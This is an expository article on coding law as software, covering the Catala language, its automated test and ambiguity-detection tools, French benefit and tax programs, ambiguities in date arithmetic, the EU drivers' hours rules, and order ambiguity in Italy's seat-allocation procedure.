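Pairing a lawyer with a programmer helps only if the lawyer can tell when the code is wrong. Merigoux and colleagues tested this on 18 graduate law students in Paris, none of whom had programmed before. In a two-hour video session, the students heard about the project and subsection (a), spent ten minutes reading the subsection's code and filled in a questionnaire. They then questioned the designers for 15 minutes and filled it in again. One question was whether they could certify that the code did exactly what the law required and nothing more.

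It did not, because the researchers had written "at least" where the code needed "at most". In the second round, seven students said they could certify the code. Two of them had spotted the bug, so their willingness to certify is rather puzzling. The other five had missed it.

The researchers found the result very encouraging after such a short introduction. The students were French and new to American tax law, so specialists with some training would probably do better. Still, most of the students who were confident enough to vouch for the code were wrong, and a lawyer's approval is weak evidence that a program is correct if the lawyer has only read it.

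Running the program on a few cases is a better way to catch this kind of mistake. If someone reversed the two-year test, a person who had lived in the house for four years would get no exclusion, and any tax lawyer would notice the error. Catala helps by printing a log that links each step of a calculation to its place in the statute. But running cases doesn't catch everything. The team's program for French family benefits agreed with the official simulator on the cases they compared, and they found the error in OpenFisca only by reading its code closely.

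### Searching for gaps and conflicts automatically

People who write test cases by hand tend to miss the unusual ones, which is why Goutagny and colleagues built CUTECat. On their toy income tax, where both reduced rates apply to poor families with three children, the tool starts with a household that has no income and no children. The program checks whether income is at most $10,000 (yes) and whether there are at least three children (no). CUTECat reverses the second answer and asks a solver for a household that fits, and the solver returns one with three children. It then reverses the answer about income. Four households cover every path:

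| Income | Children | Result |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 0 | 10 percent rate, no tax due |
| $0 | 3 | **conflict** |
| $10,000.01 | 2 | 20 percent rate, $2,000 due |
| $10,000.01 | 3 | 15 percent rate, $1,500 due |

Solvers tend to produce amounts such as $10,000.01, which are unpleasant to check by hand. CUTECat therefore tries multiples of 100 first, then multiples of 10, then whole numbers. In one run on French housing benefits, 87 percent of the 17,435 test cases used multiples of 100.

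CUTECat needed 10 test cases for an American rule about employee discounts, 17 for the French minimum wage, and 381 for part of the French income tax. The program for French housing benefits is far larger, at 19,655 lines including the legal text. For the benefits paid to tenants, CUTECat generated 186,390 cases in 6 hours and 37 minutes and found only the known conflict over shared bedrooms.

Because these were mature programs for laws already in force, the researchers expected few errors, so they also planted the 20 faults. CUTECat took about half a second on average to reach each one, which is fast enough for drafters to check a proposed amendment while still writing it.

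Section 121 would be harder for CUTECat than this suggests, because its code adds up days from lists of periods and compares the totals with two years. CUTECat only partly supports dates and lists. It can run a program that uses them, but it can't always work out which dates would make the program take a new path, so it may miss some paths.

CUTECat would also not flag the bug that the students missed, just as it would accept either formula for the fare rule. It might generate a case in which the wrong answer is obvious, but a lawyer would have to look at that case to notice, and nobody can check 186,390 cases. Some aren't worth checking because they describe impossible households, such as one in an overseas territory with a housing zone that no overseas territory has. Goutagny and colleagues suggest that lawyers specify which combinations of facts can occur, so programmers can exclude the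 others from the search.

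## French family and housing benefits rebuilt from the legal texts

The team that coded the nationality act had no other program to compare with theirs. French family and housing benefits offered a better test, because official software already calculated both. In *Experience report*, a January 2023 conference talk, Merigoux notes that few researchers had tried to reproduce a program already run by a public administration. Most had coded parts of the law that no official software applied.

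### Family benefits and an overseas exception

France created its family benefits in the early 1930s to raise the birth rate. Families received them whatever their income until a reform in 2015 lowered the amount for wealthy households. The calculation has four steps:

1. Work out which children count, given their ages and any income of their own.
2. Set the base amount from the household's income, where it lives and a coefficient that the government updates each year for inflation.
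3. Adjust the amount if separated parents take turns looking after a child or if social services have custody.
4. Apply special rules if a child is exactly at the age limit or the household's income is just above a threshold.

The family benefit rules come from 27 articles of the Social Security Code and various executive orders. Merigoux and colleagues translated them into about 1,500 lines of Catala, including the legal text. Their results matched those of mes-droits-sociaux.gouv.fr, the government's benefits simulator, but the simulator didn't cover children in the custody of social services. They also read the simulator's source file on family benefits, which was public as part of OpenFisca and only 365 lines long.

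They found that the overseas exception to the income cap (article L755-12 of the Code) was missing there, a mistake unrelated to custody. The two programs would have given different results for a well-off couple in Martinique with one child, so the team's test cases can't have included such a couple.

This was a software bug, not an ambiguity in the law, but it's an easy mistake to make. The overseas exception is in article L755-12, far from other rules on family benefits in articles such as L521-3, so a programmer who worked only from those articles would miss it.

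### Housing benefits and the code nobody could use

Housing benefits are a much larger system, costing about €18 billion a year and going to more than 5.5 million recipients. They have grown out of many reforms and consist of three schemes: two housing allowances dating from 1945 and 1971, which officials call AL, and a personalised benefit from 1977 called APL. The calculation has six modes, four formulas and many exceptional cases. The government's published guide to it is 80 pages long.

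In *Règles, calcul et politique*, Merigoux, Alauzen and Slimani (2022) wanted to compare the official software with the law it applies. Alauzen is a sociologist who studies how the French state uses digital technology, and the other two worked at Inria, the national computer science institute. The software belongs to the CNAF, the national family benefits agency, which uses two systems.

The older system, CRISTAL, dates from about 1997. The CNAF has published its code, as a 2016 law requires of French administrations, but the team found it unreadable. It is written in COBOL, a programming language from around 1960, and relies on a separate software-engineering tool. Size probably added to the difficulty, since the agency's COBOL code for all its benefits runs to 6.9 million lines. The newer system dates from about 2018 and uses Oracle Intelligent Advisor, a commercial product. The CNAF had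 not published that code, so the team decided to rewrite the calculation from the legal texts.

The rebuild drew on 106 pages of statutes and regulations and took about 7,000 lines of code, and the law and code together filled 285 pages. A lawyer and a programmer spent 50 hours coding together, or about two pages of law an hour. Legal research and other programming tasks took another 120 hours. In total, the work would take one person between one and a half and two months, which is not much for a benefit of this size, so a ministry could do the same before publishing a regulation.

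By rebuilding the program, the team learned which decisions a programmer has to make to code the law, but not what the CNAF's programmers had decided. To find out more, they looked at the forms claimants fill in and interviewed officials.

### Imprecision, simplification and invisibilization

Merigoux and colleagues describe a typical coding session. The lawyer collects the relevant texts in advance, then goes through them with the programmer paragraph by paragraph, asking whether there is anything to calculate. If there is, they may have to decide how to treat a borderline case or whether the program needs another input. These tiny decisions together amount to an interpretation of the law, though usually nobody calls it that.

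A new input to the program usually means asking the claimant another question, so some programming choices are visible on the official forms even when the code is unreadable.

*Rules, Computation and Politics*, an article about the project by Merigoux, Alauzen and Slimani, describes three kinds of choice that developers had made without anyone noticing: imprecision, simplification and invisibilization. The team's slides give three unlabelled examples that seem to match these kinds.

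The requirement that claimants give a date of conception is probably an example of imprecision. The team suspects that this date was used because it made the calculation easier. A program can count forward from it, but many people know it only roughly, so an exact calculation may start from a guess. The date is also medical information, which claimants have to disclose, probably for the sake of convenience.

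As an example of simplification, the form offers fewer options for the claimant's family situation than the law does, and the team thought this could confuse people. In a hypothetical case, someone who has separated from a spouse but not divorced would struggle with a form that offered only "single" and "couple". The program would then calculate correctly from whichever answer the person picked.

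Invisibilization means that a choice disappears from view. The slides mention a borderline case between APL and AL in which the outcome favours the claimant, and it may have gone unnoticed. Such choices could last a long time, because people who receive slightly too much have little reason to complain, while a choice that cost claimants money would lead to at least some appeals.

### Errors in the published rules

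The team also found errors in the regulations. One ministerial order gave an amount as "459 €" instead of €59.47. A table of parameters was also missing from an order. The team reported both errors, and an order of 29 July 2022 corrected them.

A programmer can hardly overlook a missing table, because the program can't calculate anything that depends on it. The wrong amount was easier to miss, because Catala would accept 459 as readily as 59.47 and the program would run without an error. To catch the mistake, somebody had to notice that the figure was out of line with the rest of the calculation or with an earlier version of the order. Coding probably helps because people have to handle every number in a regulation, but they can still enter a wrong one without questioning it.

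Merigoux and colleagues don't treat such errors as scandalous. They regard correcting and improving published texts as a normal part of regulatory work.

The housing rules have one provision for tenants who share a flat and another for tenants who rent a single bedroom. Someone who shares a rented bedroom with a roommate falls under both, and it is unclear from the texts which should prevail. The administrations considered this case unlikely and never resolved the conflict. They may be right that it is rare, but with 5.5 million recipients, a situation that affects one in a million would still affect five or six people. The CNAF's software presumably handles such claims somehow, in which case a programmer or a caseworker has already chosen which provision to apply.

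Leaving aside some trouble with dates, the findings from both projects can be sorted as follows:

| Finding | Kind of problem | Who can correct it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenFisca applied the income cap to overseas families with one child | Software bug | OpenFisca's maintainers, who did |
| "459 €" for €59.47 | Misprint | The ministries, which did |
| Missing table of parameters | Gap | The ministries, which did |
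| Tenants who share a rented bedroom | Conflict between two provisions | The ministries, which gave no answer |
| Question about the date of conception | Software choice | The CNAF |
| Simplified family situation | Software choice | The CNAF |
| Borderline case between APL and AL | Software choice, perhaps hiding an ambiguity | The CNAF, or the ministries if the law is unclear |

Goutagny and colleagues call the bedroom case an ambiguity, which is also fair, since a reader could argue for either provision. Apart from that case and possibly the last one, none of these problems comes from a sentence with two meanings. Rebuilding the benefits exposed more mistakes and unrecorded decisions than ambiguous wording.

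### Rule writers and programmers

The team held four interviews with ten officials from the government's housing, budget and social security directorates to find out how the rules come to be written. They had also approached the CNAF's IT department but got few replies.

The housing benefit regulations are written by state engineers trained in public works, not lawyers, who work in specialised offices at the housing ministry. The team thought these regulations resembled technical standards more than political decisions. *Rules, Computation and Politics* also reports that nobody in the administration had an overview of the whole field, which might explain how two provisions could overlap without anyone noticing.

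These officials work on one side of what the article calls a "frontier of automation", and the CNAF's programmers work on the other. But if the CNAF tells the ministry that a rule is impossible to implement, the ministry rewrites it. The limits of a computer system from the 1990s can therefore influence what the regulations require.

The CNAF is less likely to refer an ambiguous rule back to the ministry, because a programmer can implement it by choosing one reading. Once the program works, the CNAF has no pressing reason to contact anyone, and the drafters may never learn that there was a choice. They can't easily find out for themselves, because the ministries that supervise the CNAF have no access to its source code and lack the expertise to inspect or reproduce it. The ministries set targets for improving the software, but the CNAF itself chooses them.

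This account comes almost entirely from the ministries' side. The CNAF's programmers might describe more contact with the drafters than ten ministry officials knew of. The programmers in Merigoux's earlier interviews, for example, phoned the lawyers who wrote their specifications. But they often never looked at the statute itself, so they could not have seen an ambiguity that a specification had already settled.

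A poor specification can do a lot of harm. Merigoux and colleagues cite Louvois, a payroll system for the French army. It had to handle more than 174 bonuses and allowances, and it left some soldiers' families without pay for months. The chief of the defence staff told a parliamentary inquiry that the core of the system had probably been specified badly or in too little detail.

Coding in pairs only partly solves this. The lawyer can explain the law and may recognise an ambiguity, but usually has no authority to resolve it, so somebody still has to write to the ministry and get an answer.

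Merigoux and colleagues also recommend publishing the code, so that anyone affected by a benefit can see and challenge the administration's interpretation of the law. But publication alone isn't enough, since CRISTAL's code is public and the researchers still couldn't use it.

### Catala in the French administration

It is unclear whether any French agency was using Catala to calculate real taxes or benefits in 2025 or 2026. The evidence from those years mostly concerns research. In February 2026, the project won the first Scientific Interdisciplinarity Award, which French learned societies, the research organisation CNRS and the association France Universités give jointly. Université Paris-Saclay's *The “Catala” project receives the Scientific Interdisciplinarity Award* (2026) describes Catala as a project that combines computer science, digital law and social science, led by Merigoux, Alauzen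 and the lawyer Liane Huttner.

The documentation on OCaml's *package catala* page still describes Catala as a research project with a compiler that is "yet unstable and lacks some of its features". Older versions carried the same warning, so it may be out of date. The page also lists tools that working programmers would expect, including an editor extension that helps them run tests.

Catala's designers planned for official use. The compiler translates Catala programs into languages that an agency already uses, so the agency wouldn't have to replace its whole system at once. Speed shouldn't be an obstacle either, because the compiled program for family benefits takes about half a millisecond per household.

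The tax administration did take an interest in a related project. It calculates income tax with programs written in M, its own language, which dates from 1990 and has become hard to maintain. *A Modern Compiler for the French Tax Code* (Merigoux, Monat and Protzenko, 2021) presented Mlang, a new compiler to replace the ageing software that processes M, and the administration was moving to it at the time. Mlang lets the administration keep its existing M code, whereas adopting Catala would mean translating the tax statutes into code again, with a lawyer checking each paragraph.

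## Dates and time limits: leap days, months and drivers' hours

Section 121 allows a widow two years from her spouse's death for selling the home. If the spouse died on 29 February 2004, that period has no obvious last day, because 2006 had no 29 February. A programmer who relies on existing date software will get an answer that depends on the software. Java's standard date library returns 28 February 2006, while the `date` command in Coreutils, a common set of command-line tools, returns 1 March.

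In *Formalizing Date Arithmetic and Statically Detecting Ambiguities for the Law*, Monat, Fromherz and Merigoux (2024) compared these tools while looking for a safe way to handle dates in Catala. They also found that spreadsheets such as Google Sheets give inconsistent results. The function EDATE adds 18 years to 29 February 2004 and returns 28 February 2022, but DATEDIF, which counts the full years between two dates, returns 17 for the same pair. An official who used EDATE to find a claimant's 18th birthday and DATEDIF to calculate their age would record the claimant as 17 on that birthday.

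Leap days are the rarest form of the problem. In an ordinary year, seven dates have no matching date in the next month: 29, 30 and 31 January, and the last days of March, May, August and October. Coreutils turns 31 January 2023 plus one month into "31 February", carries the three surplus days over and arrives at 3 March. But 1 February plus one month is 1 March, so a one-month period that starts a day later ends two days earlier. Catala originally used the same method because it relied on a library that did.

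### Adding first, rounding afterwards

Monat and colleagues separate the addition from the rounding. Their method adds a period to a date in three steps:

1. Add the years and months without touching the day. 29 February 2004 plus two years becomes "29 February 2006".
2. If that date doesn't exist, round it down to the last day of the month, round it up to the first day of the next month, or stop with an error.
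3. Add the days by counting along the calendar.

If *r* is the chosen rounding, the whole calculation is

date + (*y* years, *m* months, *d* days) = round*ᵣ*(date + *y* years + *m* months) + *d* days

The method rounds only once because adding a year should give the same result as adding 12 months. Adding one year and one month to 29 February 2020 gives 29 March 2021. If the program also rounded up after adding the year, it would reach 1 March 2021 and then 1 April.

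They call a date expression *ambiguous* if computing it without rounding produces an error or, equivalently, if rounding up and rounding down give different dates. This definition suits the legal problem because a lawyer could defend either 28 February or 1 March as the end of the widow's two years.

A rule that adds both days and months is also ambiguous if it doesn't say which to add first. If nonexistent dates are rounded down to the last day of the month, 30 March plus one day plus one month is 30 April, but adding the month first gives 1 May. Splitting a period can also change the result. 31 March plus two months is 31 May, but adding one month and then another gives 30 May, so a programmer who simplified "1 month + 1 month" to "2 months" would change the rule. The researchers checked their work with a proof assistant, a program that verifies mathematical proofs, and they admit that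 their first intuitions about which properties held were often wrong. They proved that a later start date never gives an earlier result, as long as the program always rounds in the same direction.

### Running a program under both roundings

An ambiguous date often does not affect the result. Suppose a program checks whether some date plus one month falls on or before 15 March 2023. Rounding can only give the last day of a month or the first day of the next, and both fall on the same side of 15 March. Monat and colleagues wanted warnings only where the rounding could change a result.

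They used static analysis for this. Static analysis examines a program for all possible inputs without running it on each one. Their tool, Mopsa, in effect runs the program under both roundings at once. It tracks constraints such as "the day is 29 and the month is February", and splits each addition of months into the cases that need rounding and the cases that don't. When the program compares two dates, Mopsa tries to prove that the answer is the same under both roundings. If it can't, it prints the constraints under which the answers may differ.

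One of their examples comes from the housing-benefit program. The code adds two years to a birthday, moves to the first day of the resulting month and asks whether the current date is earlier than that. For a child born on 29 February 2004, it runs as follows:

| Step | Rounding down | Rounding up |
|---|---|---|
| Birthday plus two years | 28 February 2006 | 1 March 2006 |
| First day of that month | 1 February 2006 | 1 March 2006 |
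| Is 10 February 2006 earlier? | **no** | **yes** |

The two roundings give different results for this child on 10 February 2006 and on any other day that month. The rounded dates are one day apart, but moving them to the first of the month increases the gap to four weeks. Mopsa's output pointed to exactly these cases, in which the child was born on 29 February and the current date is in February two years later.

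Unlike CUTECat, Mopsa could find this ambiguity, because the researchers had supplied both readings in advance. Listing the readings is easy for dates, which can be rounded in only two ways, but nobody has such a list for the ambiguities in an ordinary sentence.

Mopsa automatically flagged two date computations in the housing-benefit program, including the age limit above. It could not yet follow periods defined elsewhere in the program, so the researchers extracted the computations that used them by hand and found 16 more comparisons that depended on the rounding. Ten of these could go wrong only if the current date was before 2023, and Mopsa proved them safe once the researchers ruled out earlier dates. The other six could still affect new claims.

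The rounding will affect few people. About one person in 1,461 is born on 29 February, which would be fewer than 4,000 of the 5.5 million recipients. It matters to them only if a decision falls on one of the disputed days.

### Who chooses the rounding

Catala now stops with an error whenever a date calculation needs rounding and nobody has stated which way to round. Monat and colleagues chose this default because they consider the direction of rounding a legal rule. An agency whose programmers picked a direction arbitrarily would be interpreting the law, and a claimant who lost out could challenge the choice in court. Programmers can set the rounding separately for each part of a program, and they are supposed to justify it with a legal reference or interpretation.

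With this default, a claimant born on 29 February may get no answer if nobody has settled the question by the time the program is in use. The researchers expect some developers to put the decision off until such incidents occur, and they hope that Mopsa's examples will give developers something concrete to take to their legal department before then.

The team had to choose a rounding rule themselves for three articles in the French codes that compare a claimant's age with a fixed number of years. They rounded up, so someone born on 29 February 2004 turns 18 on 1 March 2022, and tried to contact the responsible agencies to find out whether this was right.

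They think it would be better to calculate the benefit both ways and pay the claimant the more favourable result, in line with a general principle of French social security law. This would work well for a single benefit. But a claimant may gain from being 18 under one rule and 17 under another, and the agency would then treat the same person as both 17 and 18 on the same day. The proposal also can't settle a deadline between two private parties, since any extra day for one is a loss to the other.

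Some laws resolve these ambiguities explicitly. Under Article 641 of the French code of civil procedure, a time limit in months or years ends on the day with the same number as the day it started. "Failing an identical date, the period expires on the last day of the month" (translation by French Business Law). Two years from 29 February 2004 therefore end on 28 February 2006. The article also requires months to be counted before days, which removes the ambiguity about order. Switzerland's *Code des obligations*, as published by droit-bilingue.ch, also has a fallback for missing days, and it defines a term of "eight days" as eight full days, not a week.

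Another rule can make the rounding irrelevant. Under article 642 of the French code, a time limit that would end on a weekend or public holiday runs until the next working day, according to the European e-Justice Portal. One month from 31 January 2026 is Saturday 28 February if rounded down and Sunday 1 March if rounded up, so both deadlines move to Monday 2 March.

But article 641 governs time limits in court proceedings, so it doesn't determine when a benefit claimant turns 18. Monat and colleagues found that such provisions tend to be narrow and that other branches of law may use a different convention or none. Detailed rules don't always help either. The American federal rule on calculating court deadlines has 27 notes and amendments.

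Mistakes about dates can have serious consequences even when the law is clear. In Bowles v. Russell, which the US Supreme Court decided in 2007, a judge had given Bowles 17 days to appeal when the law allowed only 14. Bowles relied on the judge's date, missed the real deadline and lost the right to appeal.

### Seconds, minutes and truck drivers

Catala's date library works in whole days because taxes and benefits rarely need anything finer, but the EU's rules on truck and bus drivers' hours do. Under Regulation 561 of 2006, a driver who has driven for four and a half hours must take a 45-minute break, and further limits apply to each day, week and fortnight. A device called a tachograph records what the driver does. At a roadside check, police run the recording through software and may fine the driver on the spot. Since July 2026 the rules have also covered vans in international transport,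 according to CORTE's *How to assess the obligation to fit a tachograph in LCVs* (2026).

A group of logicians tried to turn parts of the drivers' hours rules into formulas so that they could prove tachograph software correct. In *To drive or not to drive*, Fernández-Duque, Joosten and colleagues (2021) report that one driving pattern can be lawful while a nearly identical one is unlawful.

One cause is the way the software converts seconds into minutes. Joosten and Montoya García (2024), in *Le Nozze di Giustizia*, explain the two rules involved, which come from a separate EU regulation on tachographs:

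- A minute between two minutes of driving counts entirely as driving.
- Any other minute counts as whichever activity lasted longest without interruption. In a tie, the latest of the tied activities wins.

Suppose a driver alternates 30 seconds of driving with 30 seconds of rest for five hours. The result depends on when each minute starts:

| Start of the minute | Contents of the minute | Counts as |
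|---|---|---|
| As the driving begins | 30 s driving, 30 s rest | rest |
| One second earlier | 1 s rest, 30 s driving, 29 s rest | driving |

If a driver drives in half-minute bursts for five hours, moving the clock by one second can turn five hours of recorded rest into five hours of illegal driving. The regulation requires UTC, the international time standard, which includes occasional leap seconds, but tachographs use Unix time, which ignores them. The two clocks differ by 27 seconds, and starting the minutes 27 seconds earlier has the same effect as the one-second shift. Nobody drives like this, but Joosten and Montoya García cite differences of about 8 percent in recorded driving time between the two clocks on real data.

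The regulation names the clock and the manufacturers used another, so the wording isn't ambiguous here. The defect in the text is that such a small discrepancy matters so much. The rules also produce an odd result without any discrepancy, because a two-minute stop counts as rest. A driver can drive for a minute, stop for two, drive for another minute and repeat this 135 times. That adds up to four and a half hours of driving in nine hours of stop-and-go traffic, and it is legal without a 45-minute break.

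### Which week a journey or a rest belongs to

The regulation limits driving to nine hours a day, or ten hours at most twice a week, and defines a week as running from Monday 00:00 to Sunday 24:00. It doesn't specify which week a drive belongs to if it starts on Sunday evening and ends on Monday morning. Suppose a driver has already driven ten hours on two days this week and starts a third ten-hour drive on Sunday night. The third drive is legal only if it counts towards next week. According to Joosten and Montoya García, tachograph programs differ on this point, and some let the user choose the allocation that gives the smallest fine.

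Close reading exposed other defects. The definition of daily driving time covers driving between two daily rests, or between a daily and a weekly rest. It omits driving between two weekly rests, so on a literal reading the daily limit doesn't apply there. In article 8.2, a driver "shall have taken" a new daily rest within 24 hours of the previous one. If the rest must be over by then, as the tense suggests, no driver could take the longer weekly rest that the regulation also requires. *When logic lays down the law* points out that the Portuguese version avoids this problem by requiring only that the driver take the rest within the 24 hours.

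In *Specification languages for computational laws versus basic legal principles*, Guintchev, Joosten and colleagues (2025) note that calculating drivers' hours has led to court cases in Spain, France and Germany. They stress that the troublesome terms include some that look clear and are explicitly defined in the regulation.

The group's main formal work concerned weekly rest. *The Second Order Traffic Fine* (De Almeida Borges, Conejero Rodríguez and colleagues, 2019) formalizes the definitions of a week and of a regular weekly rest (at least 45 hours), and simplified versions of the rules for assigning rests to weeks and making up for short ones. Under article 8.9, a rest that falls in two weeks may count for either week but not both.

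In one example, a driver takes four rests of 68 hours, each running from one week into the next, and then a 45-hour rest in the sixth week. Every rest is long enough, but there are only four for the first five weeks, so one of those weeks is left without a rest and is in breach. Which week that is depends on how the rests are assigned to weeks.

A program doesn't have to try every allocation to discover this. The researchers proved that each week can have its own rest exactly when two conditions hold:

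1. Every week overlaps with at least one sufficiently long rest.
2. If one week's only rest runs on into the next week, and a later week's only rest began in the week before, some week between them has a rest entirely of its own.

The driver in the example fails the second condition, because the first week has only a late rest, the fifth has only an early one, and the rests in between all straddle two weeks.

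The allocation can also place a violation in an unexpected week. In an example from *When logic lays down the law*, a driver works through most of a week, starts resting at noon on Sunday and returns the following Saturday. That rest has to count toward the first week, so the second week has none, and the driver gets a fine for a week spent almost entirely at rest. Another rest from Sunday to Saturday would make the second week legal and move the violation to the third, and so on. Tachograph records may be erased after a year, and without the first week's records the whole schedule would look lawful.

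Article 8.6 adds a further complication. It allows a reduced weekly rest of at least 24 hours, but not two weeks in a row, and the driver must make up the missing hours before the end of the third week after it. Consider weekly rests of 44, 45, 45, 45, 24 and 45 hours, with no extra rest at other times:

- The first week is one hour short. The driver can't borrow the hour from the second week, because there would then be two reduced weeks in a row. Borrowing it from the fourth week would cause the same problem with the fifth.
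- The hour therefore has to come from the third week, which is then one hour short itself and needs compensation by the end of the sixth.
- The fourth and sixth weeks are both next to the reduced fifth week, and the fifth is already at the minimum. Nothing is left to borrow from.

The schedule is illegal, but its last five weeks are legal on their own, and its first five are legal as long as the driver can still take a longer rest in the sixth. Adding more 45-hour weeks in the middle doesn't make the schedule legal, so a violation can depend on two weeks that are years apart. The article also sets no earliest date for the compensation, so on a literal reading a long rest taken three years earlier would count.

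These examples use the 2006 wording. The EU has since allowed some drivers to take two reduced rests in a row. The European Union's *EU rules for working in road transport* describes this as one of the differences between its rules and those in neighbouring countries.

The choice of formal language also affects how easily a rule can be encoded. The group first tried linear temporal logic, which has operators such as "next" and "until" but no convenient way to add up time. *Model-checking in the Foundations of Algorithmic Law* (Müller and Joosten, 2023) shows the effect on the simple rule that weekly driving must not exceed 56 hours. The obvious formula lists every permitted arrangement of driving minutes in a week, which takes more than 10²⁷⁸⁴ cases. This length results from the logic and is not evidence that the rule is unclear. The group then switched to an automaton with stopwatches that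 run during some activities and pause during others, so the same rule needs only a stopwatch for driving and a check on its value.

For weekly rest, by contrast, de Almeida Borges and colleagues suggest changing the law. Their version would require two weekly rests in any two consecutive weeks, at least one of them regular, and at least 180 hours of weekly rest in any four consecutive weeks. An inspector could then find the violation in the schedule above from its first four weeks alone, because they contain only 179 hours of weekly rest.

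## The Italian electoral law and its three seat-allocation algorithms

The Italian electoral law contained a much longer procedure than the French rule on court deadlines and, unlike that rule, did not specify the order of the steps. That order could determine who sat in parliament.

Italy elected the 400 members of its Chamber of Deputies in September 2022. Voters filled 147 seats in single-member districts and 8 overseas. The other 245 seats were allocated proportionally, starting at the national level. A national office first calculated how many of these seats each party had won, counting a coalition as one party. Under article 83(1)(h), it then divided each party's seats among 27 constituencies. Later steps divided them among the parties in each coalition and among 49 smaller areas called colleges.

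Silvia Crafa, in *Sull’indeterminatezza della procedura di attribuzione dei seggi nella legge elettorale italiana*, a technical report from June 2023, breaks the article into six steps for each constituency:

1. Find the number of proportional seats in the constituency.
2. Divide the total vote of the qualifying parties there by that number and drop the fraction. The result is the quotient, roughly the price of a seat in votes.
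3. Divide each party's vote by the quotient.
4. Give each party as many seats as the whole-number part of its result.
5. Give the leftover seats to the parties with the largest decimal parts, at most one each.
6. Exclude from step 5 any party that has already received all the seats it won nationally.

After that, the office compares each party's total with its national entitlement. If one party has too many seats and another too few, the office moves seats from the first to the second. It takes them where the first party won them with its smallest decimal parts, and gives them to the second party in the same constituency if possible.

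The six steps are clear for a single constituency, but the article doesn't specify how to repeat them for 27. This matters in step 6, because whether a party has "already" received all its seats depends on which seats the office has handed out by then.

### Three ways to repeat the steps

Crafa found at least three procedures that fit the text:

```
Reading A
    for each constituency:
        hand out the whole-number seats
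        hand out the leftover seats, skipping any party
            that has reached its national total by now

Reading B
    for each constituency:
        hand out the whole-number seats
    for each constituency:
        hand out the leftover seats, skipping any party
            that has reached its national total by now

Reading C
    for each constituency:
        hand out the whole-number seats
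    list the parties that have reached their national total
    for each constituency:
        hand out the leftover seats, skipping only
            the parties on the list
    repair any surpluses
```

The repair also follows A and B, though B normally leaves it nothing to do. Crafa considers A the most natural reading.

Suppose two constituencies, North and South, have three seats and 300 votes each, so the quotient is 100 in both. Party X has 170 votes in the North and 155 in the South, and party Y has 130 and 145. Nationally, X has 325 votes and Y has 275, which entitles each to three of the six seats.

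In both constituencies, each party gets one whole-number seat and one seat remains. X has the larger decimal part in both, with 0.70 against 0.30 in the North and 0.55 against 0.45 in the South.

Under reading A, if the office starts in the North, X gets the leftover seat there. In the South, X's whole-number seat then brings its total to three, so step 6 excludes X and the leftover seat goes to Y. If the office starts in the South, X gets the leftover seat there and Y gets the one in the North, even though X's decimal part in the North is more than twice Y's. Reading B gives the same results in this example.

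Under reading C, each party has two seats after the whole-number stage, so the exclusion list is empty. X wins both leftover seats and ends up with four, one too many. The repair takes back the seat that X won with the smaller decimal part, the one in the South, and gives it to Y.

| Reading | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| A or B, North first | X 2, Y 1 | X 1, Y 2 |
| A or B, South first | **X 1, Y 2** | **X 2, Y 1** |
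| C, either order | X 2, Y 1 | X 1, Y 2 |

Each party has three seats in every row, so someone who checked only the national totals would see no difference. Different candidates may still win the seats, because each party has its own candidates in each constituency.

### Where order ambiguity comes from

Two operations can be done in either order if neither changes anything the other uses. Crafa (2024), in *Algorithmic Thinking for the Legal Writing*, applies this test to the article. The quotients and the whole-number seats depend only on votes within a constituency, so the office can calculate them in any order. The leftover seats also depend on each party's running national total, which changes each time the office finishes a constituency. Reading C avoids this dependence on order because it uses the national totals only once, at a point where they are the same whatever the order.

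Paolo Coppola, a computer scientist at the University of Udine, calls the ambiguity operational because no word in the article is obscure. If one word is responsible, it is "already", which is clear in meaning but refers to a different moment in each reading.

A programmer translating the article into code has to decide which instructions go inside the loop and in what order the loop goes through the constituencies. Crafa reports that thinking about that order was decisive in finding the problem. As with the fare rule, another programmer could have implemented reading A and taken the constituencies in whatever order the data file had them, without noticing that this was a choice.

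Shuffling the constituencies and running the program again is an easy way to catch this. If the result changes, the program depends on an order that somebody has to justify. But a program that follows algorithm C would pass this test, and a programmer who had started with C would have no reason to suspect that the text allowed anything else.

Crafa found a second ambiguity about the order of steps in the repair procedure. The office begins with the party that has the largest surplus and tries to pass one of its seats to another party in the same constituency. Sometimes no constituency allows this. The office could then immediately move the seat between two constituencies, or it could first make the same-constituency transfers for the other parties with surpluses. Both fit the text, and they can give different results. The text also may not determine which seat a party should lose if it won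 two leftover seats in different constituencies with equal decimal parts.

### The reading that officials used

The interior ministry's handbook for the officials who carry out the count is not public, so Crafa looked for clues in parliamentary documents. In a 2019 study, the Chamber's research service describes the exclusion as covering parties that received all their seats at the whole-number stage, which is reading C. The wording of the Chamber's electoral manual for 2022 fits either A or C.

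The best evidence is a 2020 report in which the Chamber's Committee on Elections reviewed the 2018 count. Although the committee had the whole calculation, the report's prose follows the statute closely and sounds like A. Its tables, however, show leftover seats going to the largest decimal parts even when this gave a party too many seats, as under C.

Italy had used a version of B before, in the 1993 electoral law known as the Mattarella law. That law dealt with order ambiguity by requiring officials to take the constituencies from the least to the most populous. This made the result predictable, but in 1994, 1996 and 2001 the procedure left some seats that it could not assign. Officials gave them to the parties that were still short of seats, in the constituencies where those parties had their largest remainders.

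### A test on the votes of 2022

Crafa worked with small abstract examples, so it was unclear whether the readings would differ much on real votes. In July 2026, Coppola published a test using the 2022 election. His program, about 1,170 lines of Python, takes the interior ministry's vote counts for every municipality and outputs the names of the deputies. It covers 391 of the 400 seats, leaving out the Aosta Valley and the overseas seats, which are not part of the proportional procedure.

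Coppola checked the program in four ways, using reading C for the steps where the readings differ. The program reproduced the national division of seats exactly, and its vote totals for each party came within 0.06 percent of the official ones. It named the official winner for 389 of the 391 seats. Its intermediate figures agreed with the minutes of the national electoral office, apart from tiny differences in the vote data. The comparison of names also supports Crafa's conclusion about official practice, because reading A, run in the order of the official worksheets, would have got four more names wrong.

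Checking names exposed errors that party totals would have hidden. For example, the statute bases the quotient for each college on the votes of "all the lists", but the decimal parts in the minutes come out right only if one leaves out the lists that didn't qualify for seats. Coppola corrected three points of this kind after his first comparison with the official names. He settled each one from the minutes, not by fitting the program to the names. All three concern later stages that work identically under A, B and C, so the corrections can't have created the differences between the readings.

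The two mismatches have other causes. One is in Tuscany, where Chiara La Porta of the Brothers of Italy party won in two colleges. The law assigns such a candidate to the college where the party's percentage was lower, and the next candidate on the list takes the other seat. The regional office's minutes contain two different sets of percentages. Under the first set, the freed seat goes to Irene Gori, as in Coppola's program. The office used the second, which gave a seat to Francesco Michelotti instead.

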